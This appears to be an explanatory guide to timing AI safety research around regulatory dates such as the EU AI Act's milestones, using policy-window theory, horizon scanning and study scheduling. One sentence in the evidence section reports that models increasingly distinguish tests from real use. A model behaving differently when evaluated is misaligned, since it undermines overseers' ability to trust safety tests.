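# Preparing AI safety evidence ahead of foreseeable regulatory dates

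## What it means to have evidence ready before a regulatory date

Pre-positioning means producing, checking and storing evidence before the decision it should inform. Governments set the dates for many of their decisions about AI months or years ahead, such as when a consultation closes, a parliament votes or a duty on companies starts to apply. A good AI safety study, which examines how AI systems could cause serious harm or how to prevent it, can take just as long to produce. A team that starts when the decision reaches the news will usually finish after it, so think tanks, government safety institutes and expert panels try to start earlier.

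*Policy windows for the environment* (Rose, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) argues that the same conservation research may have a negligible or a transformative effect depending on when policymakers see it. The paper cites the Lawton Review, a 2010 report on conservation in the UK. The review came out when a new government that had promised to be the "greenest ever" was looking for something environmental to do, and the government's White Paper, its formal statement of policy, cited it repeatedly. Some of the same researchers had earlier interviewed 38 senior policymakers and conservation scientists about the review's success, and timing emerged as one of the main explanations.

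A regulatory milestone is any dated step in making or applying a rule, such as a consultation, a vote or the day a duty begins. The application date, when a legal duty starts to bind those it covers, tends to get the most publicity. Researchers need to know the decision date, the last day on which evidence can still change the text or the choice, which usually falls well before the application date. The two dates are two years apart for the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, lists the Act's publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and its general application date of 2 August 2026. A study published in early 2026 might have helped a company comply, but it could change the article it concerned only if legislators reopened the text.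 They did so that July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply.

Researchers who miss the decision date for a law can still provide evidence for the guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation that officials later write under it, each of which has its own decision date. These later dates are often harder to find in public documents than the application date, but they may matter more to a technical researcher because the guidelines, codes and secondary legislation tend to set out in detail what a company must test.

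### Policy windows and Kingdon's three streams

A policy window is a short period in which officials are open to considering a policy change and the evidence for it. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they must address. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, swings in the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A window opens when the streams come together, and people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use it to attach a proposal they already have to a problem that officials now care about.

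Cairney (2018) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention lurches from issue to issue, while workable solutions take years or decades to develop. Once a window for policy change opens, in Kingdon's words, it is "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". This surprises many scientists, who expect an orderly cycle that Cairney calls a fiction, in which a government notices a problem, commissions research and then picks a solution.

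The case for pre-positioning applies the same reasoning to evidence, though it fits only partly. Kingdon was writing about proposals, which need a long time because many people who could block them have to get used to them. A finding also needs some time, since other researchers have to check it and officials have to trust whoever presents it, but a laboratory can sometimes produce a usable result in weeks if the method already exists.

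Some policy windows open on a schedule and others do not. Kingdon's examples were a law coming up for renewal and an airliner crash. Rose and colleagues add the reform rounds of Europe's Common Agricultural Policy, which are scheduled, and the outbreak of Zika virus, which was not. A change of government is only partly predictable. People may know the date of an election years ahead without knowing who will win, and the winner's priorities determine which evidence gets read.

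How much of politics runs to a calendar is an empirical matter, and Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tried to measure it in Canada. Howlett first sorted windows into four types:

- routine windows, which set procedures such as budgets open;
- discretionary windows, which individual politicians open by taking up an issue;
- spillover windows, in which one issue rides in on a related one;
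- random windows, which a crisis or accident opens.

Howlett then counted how often six issues came up in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, drug abuse, capital punishment, the constitution and Native affairs. Spectral analysis, which breaks a series into its repeating cycles, showed clear cycles for all six, whereas random attention would have given a roughly flat line. Mentions of acid rain, for instance, had yearly and half-yearly cycles. Mentions of all six issues also rose around throne speeches, in which a Canadian government sets out its programme, and mentions of five rose around budgets. Howlett found no sign of random windows and concluded that the most institutionalised type is by far the most common.

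The result is encouraging for anyone planning research around a calendar, but the evidence is weak. The correlations with throne speeches were only about 0.12 to 0.22, and Howlett warned against relying heavily on six issues. He also counted mentions in parliament, which would show some cycles whatever members discussed, because parliament sits in sessions. Mentions don't show that a law followed, much less one that took account of a study. The data do suggest that scheduled events draw attention to issues with some regularity, but a calendar can't be used to predict whether the politics stream will favour action when the day comes.

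Cairney also argues that most scholars borrow the metaphor of streams and windows without connecting it to what they observe, and that a study of Washington in the 1980s is of limited use elsewhere. The streams are best used as a vocabulary for asking what is missing (a recognised problem, a workable proposal, or a political motive), and they give little help in predicting when a given rule will pass.

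### Foreseeing, responding, framing, persevering

Rose and colleagues turned this vocabulary into advice. They reviewed papers on conservation and the environment that cited Kingdon, added work that reviewers and experts suggested, and found many practical tips but no framework connecting them. They grouped the tips under four capacities and collected cases in which each capacity had led policymakers to take up scientific knowledge.

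The capacity to foresee means spotting a policy window before it opens. The main tool is horizon scanning, a structured, repeated search for upcoming issues and decisions that are not yet prominent. One group of conservation experts lists 15 such issues every year, and a related exercise scans for forthcoming legislation at national, EU and global levels. Talking to staff at parliamentary research offices also helps, because they often know what legislators will soon ask about.

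Responding depends largely on work done in advance. A systematic review, which gathers and grades all the studies on a question, takes so long that a policy window can close before it is finished. The Conservation Evidence database avoids this delay by summarising studies of conservation measures before anyone in government asks, an advantage Rose and colleagues call a "headstart". They also count knowledge of how policy gets made as part of responding, because a summary is of little use if it reaches the wrong official.

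Framing means presenting a finding so that it bears on what officials are already worried about. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds had campaigned for years, on conservation grounds, for the EU to ban the trade in wild birds, without success. When avian flu became a threat to people, the charity presented its material as a matter of human health and found policymakers far more receptive. When a UK royal commission reported on lead in petrol, the link between lead and ill health was still in dispute. The commission set that question aside and argued that industry and drivers could switch to lead-free petrol at an acceptable cost. Ministers were using the report in the House of Commons less than an hour after it came out.

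When no policy window is open, the remaining capacity is perseverance. Scientists can keep presenting the science, as the lead scientist for California's Bay-Delta does at monthly meetings of the council that manages it, or press for small changes that later ones can build on. Britain's Sites of Special Scientific Interest, for example, began in 1949 as little more than a factual label on land, and reckless damage to one became an offence only after a series of legal amendments.

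These cases illustrate the advice well but barely test it, because Rose and colleagues looked for successes and did not compare them with campaigns that foresaw, responded, framed and persevered but still lost. Their claim that the principles apply well beyond the environment is plausible, but they don't support it with evidence. The framework is useful as a checklist of ways a campaign can be unready.

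They also warn that policymakers rarely fail to act on evidence because they lack knowledge, and more often because of competing values, worldviews and interests. Cairney explains this by distinguishing uncertainty from ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more research can reduce. Ambiguity is the existence of several ways to understand the same problem, which people settle by persuasion and power. For example, a trial showing that heavy users of AI companion apps grow lonelier would reduce uncertainty about the effect. But officials may have no use for the trial until they settle whether loneliness among app users is a matter of product safety, a mental health problem or a private choice. Tobacco control is the usual example of evidence eventually changing policy, but even there, Cairney notes, campaigners combined the medical findings with emotional appeals about children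 and estimates of what smoking cost the economy.

### The evidence dilemma, and what counts as evidence

AI makes the timing problem harder because the object of study keeps changing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious damage. A fixed regulatory date makes this choice more pressing because officials must decide on that day with whatever evidence exists.

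Preparing early eases the dilemma only for some risks. Where harm is already happening, starting earlier can produce good data sooner. Risks that depend on future capabilities have no cases to count yet, so the evidence consists of modelling, theory and controlled laboratory studies, however early the work begins.

Capability evaluations, one kind of AI safety evidence, test whether a model can do something dangerous. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such tests can directly affect decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But test performance does not reliably predict what a system will do in the world, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no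 danger may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Trials with human subjects measure effects on people. Persuasion experiments have found that AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as text by human writers. These experiments cannot show how often people use AI to persuade others outside the laboratory. Measuring that requires incident records, which are patchy. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

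Forecasts and scenarios cover what nobody can observe yet. Bengio and colleagues used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Their report synthesises the findings of many studies and makes no policy recommendations. They included evidence published before December 2025 and released the report in February 2026, in time for a summit of governments in India.

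The list of contributors is a fair guide to who does this work. More than 100 experts took part, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, shared the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers came from universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research. The reviewers included civil society groups such as RAND and The Future Society, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' involvement is awkward but hard to avoid, because they hold much of the information that outsiders need and have commercial reasons not to share it.

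### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is the main test of these ideas, because its dates were public from the start. It bans some practices, puts detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency for certain others and leaves most AI alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a lift or medical device, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because it has a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Under the 2026 amendment, the rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028.

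A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. These include large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that enforcement is split between the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts advises it. *European AI Office*, the Commission's official description, says the Office has more than 125 staff in six units, one of them for AI safety. The Commission's powers under the Act include evaluating models, demanding information from their providers and imposing sanctions. The Office also develops the methods and benchmarks for these evaluations, so it both uses and produces safety evidence.

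According to the European Commission, the law will require companies that provide or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These reports should eventually fill part of the gap in incident data, but they will begin to accumulate only after the high-risk rules take effect, so legislators could not use them when writing those rules.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An evaluator who found a serious fault in a model during that year could tell the AI Office, but the Office could not yet make the company fix it. Researchers have since faced a different difficulty, because the Commission can open an investigation whenever it sees cause and there is no published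 timetable for when it will want the evidence.

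## Horizon scanning for regulatory dates

A team that wants its evidence ready in time first has to find out which decisions are coming. Some dates are written into law, but the team can learn others only by asking officials what their ministry has planned for next year. Horizon scanning makes this search routine. In conservation, a yearly list of 15 issues compiled by experts began in 2009, and a related scan of forthcoming laws began in 2011.

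### How the annual conservation scan works

The annual conservation horizon scan uses a modified Delphi method, in which experts score a set of items separately, discuss them and then score them again. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth round in enough detail for another field to copy the method.

The panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own research and on their contacts, about 700 people in all. This produced 96 issues. The organisers removed six about funding shifts that were already happening and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88.

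Each participant then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. People tire towards the end of a long list, so the organisers sent out three versions in different orders. They converted the scores to ranks so that generous scorers didn't count for more than harsh ones. They also set aside most issues that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* that panels otherwise drift towards important but familiar subjects.

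Thirty-five issues went to a workshop in September 2025. Each participant first researched four or five issues that someone else had submitted. According to Wintle and colleagues, organisers usually assign issues to non-specialists, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. Specialists will contribute during the discussion anyway. Proposers remain anonymous. The panel discussed each issue in turn and rescored it immediately afterwards, and the 15 with the highest median ranks became the published list. The panel looked more closely at two submissions prepared with help from generative AI, and neither reached the final 15.

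Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others, and the second round lets people change their minds without having to announce it.

### Whether the scanned issues materialised

Few horizon scanners go back to check their lists. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) did so in *Ten years on* for the 15 issues listed in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had since had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The team reviewed what had happened on each topic, counted mentions in journals and the news, and scored how far its importance had changed. A 2010 survey of conservation organisations suggests that the list identified issues early, since 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue.

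Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result, but members of the group that made the list also scored it. They did not examine the issues the panel missed, so nobody can say how well the list would have prepared its readers. Scoring with hindsight can also be lenient. Sutherland and colleagues count artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which was in the 2016 scan, as an issue that has since developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process recordings, which is a much more modest development.

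### Scanning for laws

The novelty filter makes this kind of scan unsuitable for finding regulatory dates. Most people who work on AI policy have heard of the AI Act's deadlines, so a panel that followed the 55% rule would probably discard them. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, uses "horizon scanning" only for the longer view and calls collecting near-term information "environmental scanning". The distinction is useful, even if few people keep to it, because a long-range scan depends on experts' hunches, while a search for dates depends mostly on legislative programmes, consultation notices and phone calls.

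Sutherland, Barlow and colleagues (2011) published the first legislative scan in the series. They thought that ecology and lawmaking were largely isolated from each other, and they wrote for scientists, since most policymakers would already know the material. They grouped the items by jurisdiction (global, European, British) and gave each a paragraph on what was changing and when. In the entry on the EU budget for 2014 to 2020, for example, they expected draft proposals in 2011 and political debate in 2012 and 2013. An ecologist with data on farm subsidies could see from this that presenting it in 2014 would be too late to influence the budget.

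The second scan, *What are the forthcoming legislative issues of interest to ecologists and conservationists* (Sutherland, Clements and colleagues, 2012), treated Britain's planned high-speed railway in the same way. The first trains were due in 2026, but Sutherland and colleagues expected a bill by the end of 2013 and noted that select committees could suggest amendments at that stage. Evidence about damaged wildlife sites was therefore needed more than a decade before the planned opening.

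No one seems to have published a check of the legislative scans' accuracy, but the second scan shows what happened to many items on the first. The European Commission presented its proposals for farm policy in 2011, as expected, and the Localism Bill became law. England's environment white paper arrived in summer instead of spring, and it contained the voluntary scheme for offsetting damage to wildlife that the first scan had described as likely. A water white paper due in summer 2011 came out that December. According to the first scan, governments would set up an international panel on biodiversity soon after a meeting in February 2011, but a year later they still had not done so. The first scan also forecast that the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, would enter into force in 2012. That required 50 ratifications, and by January 2012 only Gabon had ratified it.

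In this small sample, the scans identified upcoming developments well, but their predicted dates tended to be somewhat too early. Some delays are impossible to foresee. The eleventh list, the Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Forthcoming legislative issues of interest to ecologists and conservationists in 2021*, repeats items from the previous year because COVID-19 had postponed the meetings.

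Drug regulation offers a larger test of the same kind of forecast. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared the dates on which companies expected to apply for and receive European licences with the actual dates for 123 drugs. The companies had reported their predictions to an English scanning centre that warns the health service about new drugs. They predicted 44% of application dates to within a month but only 24% of licence dates, probably because companies control when they apply but not when the regulator approves. More than half of the licence predictions were too early.

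Licence predictions made closer to approval were only slightly more accurate. Of the 63 made in the last two years before approval, 17 were accurate (27%), compared with 9 of the 45 earlier ones (20%). The abstract's figure of 65% for the late predictions is the share of all accurate predictions that came from those two years, not their accuracy rate. A parliament has more ways to delay a law than a medicines agency has to delay a drug, but the comparison still suggests putting more trust in a date that the forecaster controls, such as the day a ministry opens its own consultation, than in one that needs other people's agreement.

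### Scans by public bodies

Several governments and parliaments publish scans that a small research group can use instead of starting its own. One is *Horizon Scan 2024*, from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of Parliament on research. Parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 universities and colleges named 2,903 topics that could matter in the next two to five years. POST divided the topics into 12 groups and used AI to cluster each group into ten themes. Parliamentary staff checked the themes, and academics reviewed the articles that followed. One of these articles, published in October 2024, covers AI in the workforce and lists a lack of guidelines and the need to retrain workers among the challenges. Using AI let far more people take part than a workshop could hold, but strange but prescient suggestions may be the first to be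 lost when software reduces thousands of answers to 120 themes.

*Ten issues to watch in 2026* (2026), the tenth in a yearly series from the European Parliament's research service, covers the effect of AI on the web as one of its issues. The service also maintains the timeline of the AI Act, which is more useful for finding dates.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) looks further ahead and is meant to help policymakers plan. Its five scenarios range from slow progress to a take-off in AI capabilities, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office developed an earlier set in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025, which is a long delay given how quickly AI changes.

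AI safety institutes also watch for emerging risks. The UK AI Security Institute helps run the *International AI Safety Report*, which partly serves as a horizon scan. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described the government as preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". These exercises mostly identify topics, so a researcher still has to find out who will decide what, and by when.

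Wintle and colleagues warn that policymakers are more likely to ignore a scan they did not ask for. One of their success stories comes from Australia's biosecurity monitoring system, whose users already had a decision to make. The system collects news of animal and plant disease from public sources, and volunteers and software sort the reports. It flagged an outbreak of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further investigation showed that other failed farms were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all such imports on arrival.

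### Turning a scan into a calendar

A list of forthcoming laws becomes a research calendar once it records, for each milestone, the application date, the decision date, the question officials must settle, the evidence that could help answer it, and the rough probability of delay. The decision date is usually the hardest to find, and a single law can have a dozen, including those for its standards, guidelines and secondary legislation.

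It helps to record the source of each date, because even official sources disagree. The European Parliament gives 29 May 2026 as the day legislators adopted the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 8 July. Both sources give the same new application dates, but a researcher hoping to influence the amendment could have lost almost six weeks by relying on the wrong adoption date.

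The start of the new US Congress in January 2027 needs a different kind of entry, since no AI law is due to take effect then. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted a policy window soon afterwards. Before the midterm elections, he argued, too many politicians were content to wait, but after them most would want to have done something about AI. The window would last until about late 2027, when the presidential primaries would give candidates a reason to keep the issue open instead of settling it.

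The table gives four dates that were still ahead in December 2026. The chances of slippage are rough judgements based on how each process has gone so far.

| Date | What happens | Decision date | Question to be decided | Evidence that could bear on it | Chance of slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new US Congress takes office | None fixed; probably before the primaries heat up in late 2027 | Whether to pass a federal AI law, and whether it overrides state laws | Tests for deception and flattery in chatbots that children use; data on lost jobs | Very low for the start of the Congress, high for any law |
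| 2 August 2027 | Each EU member state should have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new systems | Differs by country | What companies may test, and with what safeguards | Results from existing sandboxes; comparisons of sandbox tests with later performance | Moderate; trouble setting up national oversight was one reason for the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses apply | Past for the law's text; open for unfinished standards | What providers must test and document | Error and bias rates in real use; trials of human oversight | Moderate; legislators have postponed these rules once and most standards are unfinished |
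| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | Past for the law's text; open for standards and for Commission acts that narrow the rules in some sectors | Where the AI rules should add to existing product safety law | Records of product failures; comparisons of AI tests with existing safety tests | Moderate; the scope could also change while the date holds |

A team that works on American state laws, such as California's SB-53 or New York's RAISE Act, would add rows for those.

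The entries on standards matter most to technical researchers. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. These delays left time for anyone with a good method for testing high-risk systems to offer it.

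The calendar should include some milestones that don't yet have a date. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and instead pointed companies to a code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of compliance. A request for standards would be a large opportunity for people who evaluate such models. They can't schedule work around it, but they can decide now who will watch for it and which methods they would propose.

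### Betting on one forecast, or hedging

A regulatory calendar shows when decisions are due, but not what AI systems will be able to do by then. Forecasters try to predict those capabilities, but Leicht complained in *Powerless Predictions* (2025) that their results rarely shape policy strategy. He described strategy as the bottleneck between forecasting and advocacy. Many people predict the course of AI or lobby for rules, but he found almost nobody working out what the predictions imply for the lobbying.

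Leicht blamed this gap for several defeats of the AI safety movement. In 2023, its advocates did not foresee that growing economic use of AI would change governments' incentives, which he thinks led to the failure of the international safety summits. Their proposed rules applied above a threshold of computing power and became less precise as the technology changed. He believes this contributed to the veto of SB-1047, a California AI safety bill. They also exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility when those harms did not appear.

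This history is plausible, but Leicht wrote it with hindsight. He cites no 2023 forecasts from which an advocate would have learned what to do differently, and a model of how fast AI will improve is little help in predicting French diplomacy.

Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to choose one narrow prediction and build nearly everything around it. A group that expects job losses to be the first great shock would ally itself with unions, hire people who know labour policy and draft laws to help displaced workers. When the shock came, it would have a record on the subject, whereas a group that had not committed to a prediction would look opportunistic. Leicht thinks AI policy windows are too short for anyone to build that credibility after they open. He admits that an organisation whose prediction fails might become nearly obsolete, but he accepts this because he expects organisations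 to make different bets, so that the field as a whole stays covered.

One reason to hedge is that the forecasts are unreliable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed predictions of AI that can do most economically valuable work. One large survey of experts put the median date for a similar milestone at 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before. Rewording a question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The RAND team also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, reached very different conclusions.

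Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to plan for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on its probability. Governments should stay flexible and decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The RAND team agrees with Leicht that decision-makers underuse forecasts, but attributes this to how the forecasts are presented. Officials learn little from a forecast that gives an event a 20% chance unless it also shows how that chance would change under each available policy.

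The disagreement comes partly from who is taking the advice. A government has to cope with whatever happens and can't let itself become obsolete, so it has to hedge. A charity with ten staff can't prepare well for six futures, and if it fails, others can carry on. Leicht's plan is weakest in assuming that organisations will bet on different futures. Those that share a few funders and read the same forecasts may well all choose the same one. Leicht sees this danger but offers little to prevent it beyond his hope that funding and public attention will work like an efficient market.

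People who produce evidence can also hedge more easily than advocates can. A good measurement of how often chatbots deceive their users could inform a child safety bill, a European standard or an inquiry after an accident, whichever comes first. Alliances and reputation are harder to move from one subject to another. A research group can reasonably choose studies that would be useful in several possible situations while still focusing on getting to know particular officials.

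Leicht's forecast for Congress has done fairly well so far. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. By early December members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, as the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Leicht predicts a narrow window for legislation but leaves its subject broad, because he expects politicians to arrive with fixed priorities, such as child safety or jobs. He advises advocates to prepare the best available version of each, which is much closer to hedging than his essay of the year before.

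## Scheduling a study backward from a deadline

A research team that knows the decision date can work backward from it to find when the study must start. The team subtracts the time officials need to absorb the result, then the time for outside review, analysis and data collection, and finally the time for ethics approval and access to the AI models. If the start date has already passed, the team needs a faster design or a later decision to aim for.

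*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how long a safety study can take. It reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the team posted the paper 180 days later, on 18 February 2026.

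Suppose a parliament will decide on 1 December 2027 whether developers must pay for such trials, and a team wants to run a new one first. The schedule below takes its session and write-up times from the real trial. The set-up time comes from a French study of households during the 2009 flu pandemic, *Integrative study of pandemic A/H1N1 influenza infections*, which received funding in June 2009 and began visits on 4 December. The six weeks for briefing are an assumption.

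| Step | Time | Latest start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief officials | 6 weeks | 20 October 2027 | Assumption |
| Analyse, write up and review | 180 days | 23 April 2027 | The 2025 biology trial |
| Run the laboratory sessions | 8 weeks | 25 February 2027 | The 2025 biology trial |
| Write the protocol, get approvals and access, recruit | About 6 months | Late August 2026 | The French flu study |

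A team that first hears of the decision in December 2026 has almost a year left and is already more than three months late.

Some steps can overlap. The team could show officials preliminary results while it finishes the paper, and it could apply for several approvals at once. The review *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics* describes a French trial of steroids for severe flu that went through its approvals one after another. An analysis of the trial's delay concluded that getting the approvals in parallel and preparing the drugs locally would have let it start a month earlier, before the flu wave peaked.

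Cutting the pilot study is a riskier way to save time. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more weeks in the laboratory, either of which would require an even earlier start. Without that extra time, a study may meet its deadline but be inconclusive.

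### Which designs fit the time available

Model evaluations are fast when the tests already exist. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests.

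The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published data on how long evaluators had access to models before release for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked the results. The evaluator METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary findings on 1 August, six days before the release. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research also had access to that model but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

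An evaluation's lead time includes finding evaluators as well as arranging access. The code of practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tells companies to start looking for outside evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A company that ran the call and then the tests would need eight weeks, not counting contracts or the final report. Three months is a safer allowance for an evaluation that uses existing tests.

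A new benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, takes longer. Someone has to write the items, experts have to check them, and the team has to measure how well people do on them. An expert survey is simpler, but its questions need testing because small changes in wording can move a forecast by a decade or more. Lead times for both are less well documented than those for the trial. Six months for a benchmark and three for a survey are reasonable guesses until a team has its own records.

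On these figures, a team that starts in December 2026 could finish an evaluation, a survey or a benchmark before the parliament's decision a year later, but none of these measures quite what the trial measured. In a companion study to the biology trial, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that the trial did not find. Benchmarks were also a poor guide to the trial's results, because the leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but novices who used them did not complete significantly more of the tasks than the internet group.

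The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit from AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, a parliament with only the survey would have expected AI to more than double the success rate. A team that chooses a survey because it can be finished before the deadline should tell officials that it measures expert opinion, which may be wrong.

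Moving the trial from the laboratory to a computer doesn't necessarily save time either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, about as long as the laboratory sessions took.

### Protocols approved in advance

Much of the early work in a study doesn't depend on its findings, and some doesn't even depend on the exact question. Medical researchers have learned to do this work in advance because an epidemic can peak before an ethics committee has met to review a study.

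The World Health Organization's ethics committee approved a general protocol for studying patients with severe new infections in April 2013, according to *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19*. British researchers kept a version of it ready, along with the documents and agreements it needed. Docherty, Harrison and colleagues (2020) report in *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* that they activated the study on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK reported its first confirmed case. By 19 April they had enrolled 20,133 patients at 208 hospitals, and they published the findings on 22 May. The protocol suited a disease unknown in 2013 because it covered any infection of public health interest and did not depend on a diagnostic test being available.

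Preparations for the French household study began only after the 2009 pandemic had started. The organisers had planned to enrol families before the flu season, but 96% of the households joined after the first pandemic season had ended, and the team had to postpone some analyses by a year.

The British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments is a partial counterexample. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that its investigators started drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it four days later and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* dates their announcement that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives to 16 June, 99 days after drafting began. Earlier planning helped them, though. After the 2009 pandemic, Britain's public funder of health research had created a special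 category for urgent studies, and in 2020 it ran a single national process for deciding which COVID-19 studies came first. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites a group of European researchers who partly credited this planning for RECOVERY's success. An AI research team working towards an ordinary parliamentary vote can't expect regulators and ethics committees to give its study the same priority, so it has more reason to get approval early.

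An umbrella protocol, which covers many similar studies under one approval, is probably the best model for AI research. *An umbrella protocol for the clinical evaluation of diagnostics in infectious disease* (Blandford, Tunkel et al., 2026) describes one that British health officials developed for COVID-19 tests. It fixes some elements for every study, such as data protection and insurance. For others, such as how to recruit people and obtain consent, researchers choose from an approved list. A scientific committee reviews the elements that differ each time, such as the sample size, but the study doesn't have to go back to the ethics committee. When the Omicron variant appeared, an early version still needed an amendment, which was approved on 31 December 2021. Researchers began recruiting on 11 January and had tested a home kit on 1,910 people by 2 February. The current version has ethics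 approval for five years and covers other infectious diseases.

An umbrella protocol for trials of AI assistance could work in much the same way. The ethics committee would approve the consent procedure, the safety rules and a list of permitted tasks. Researchers would then specify the models, the number of participants and the comparison group for each study. A team could get the protocol approved in 2027 and use it to study a model released in 2029.

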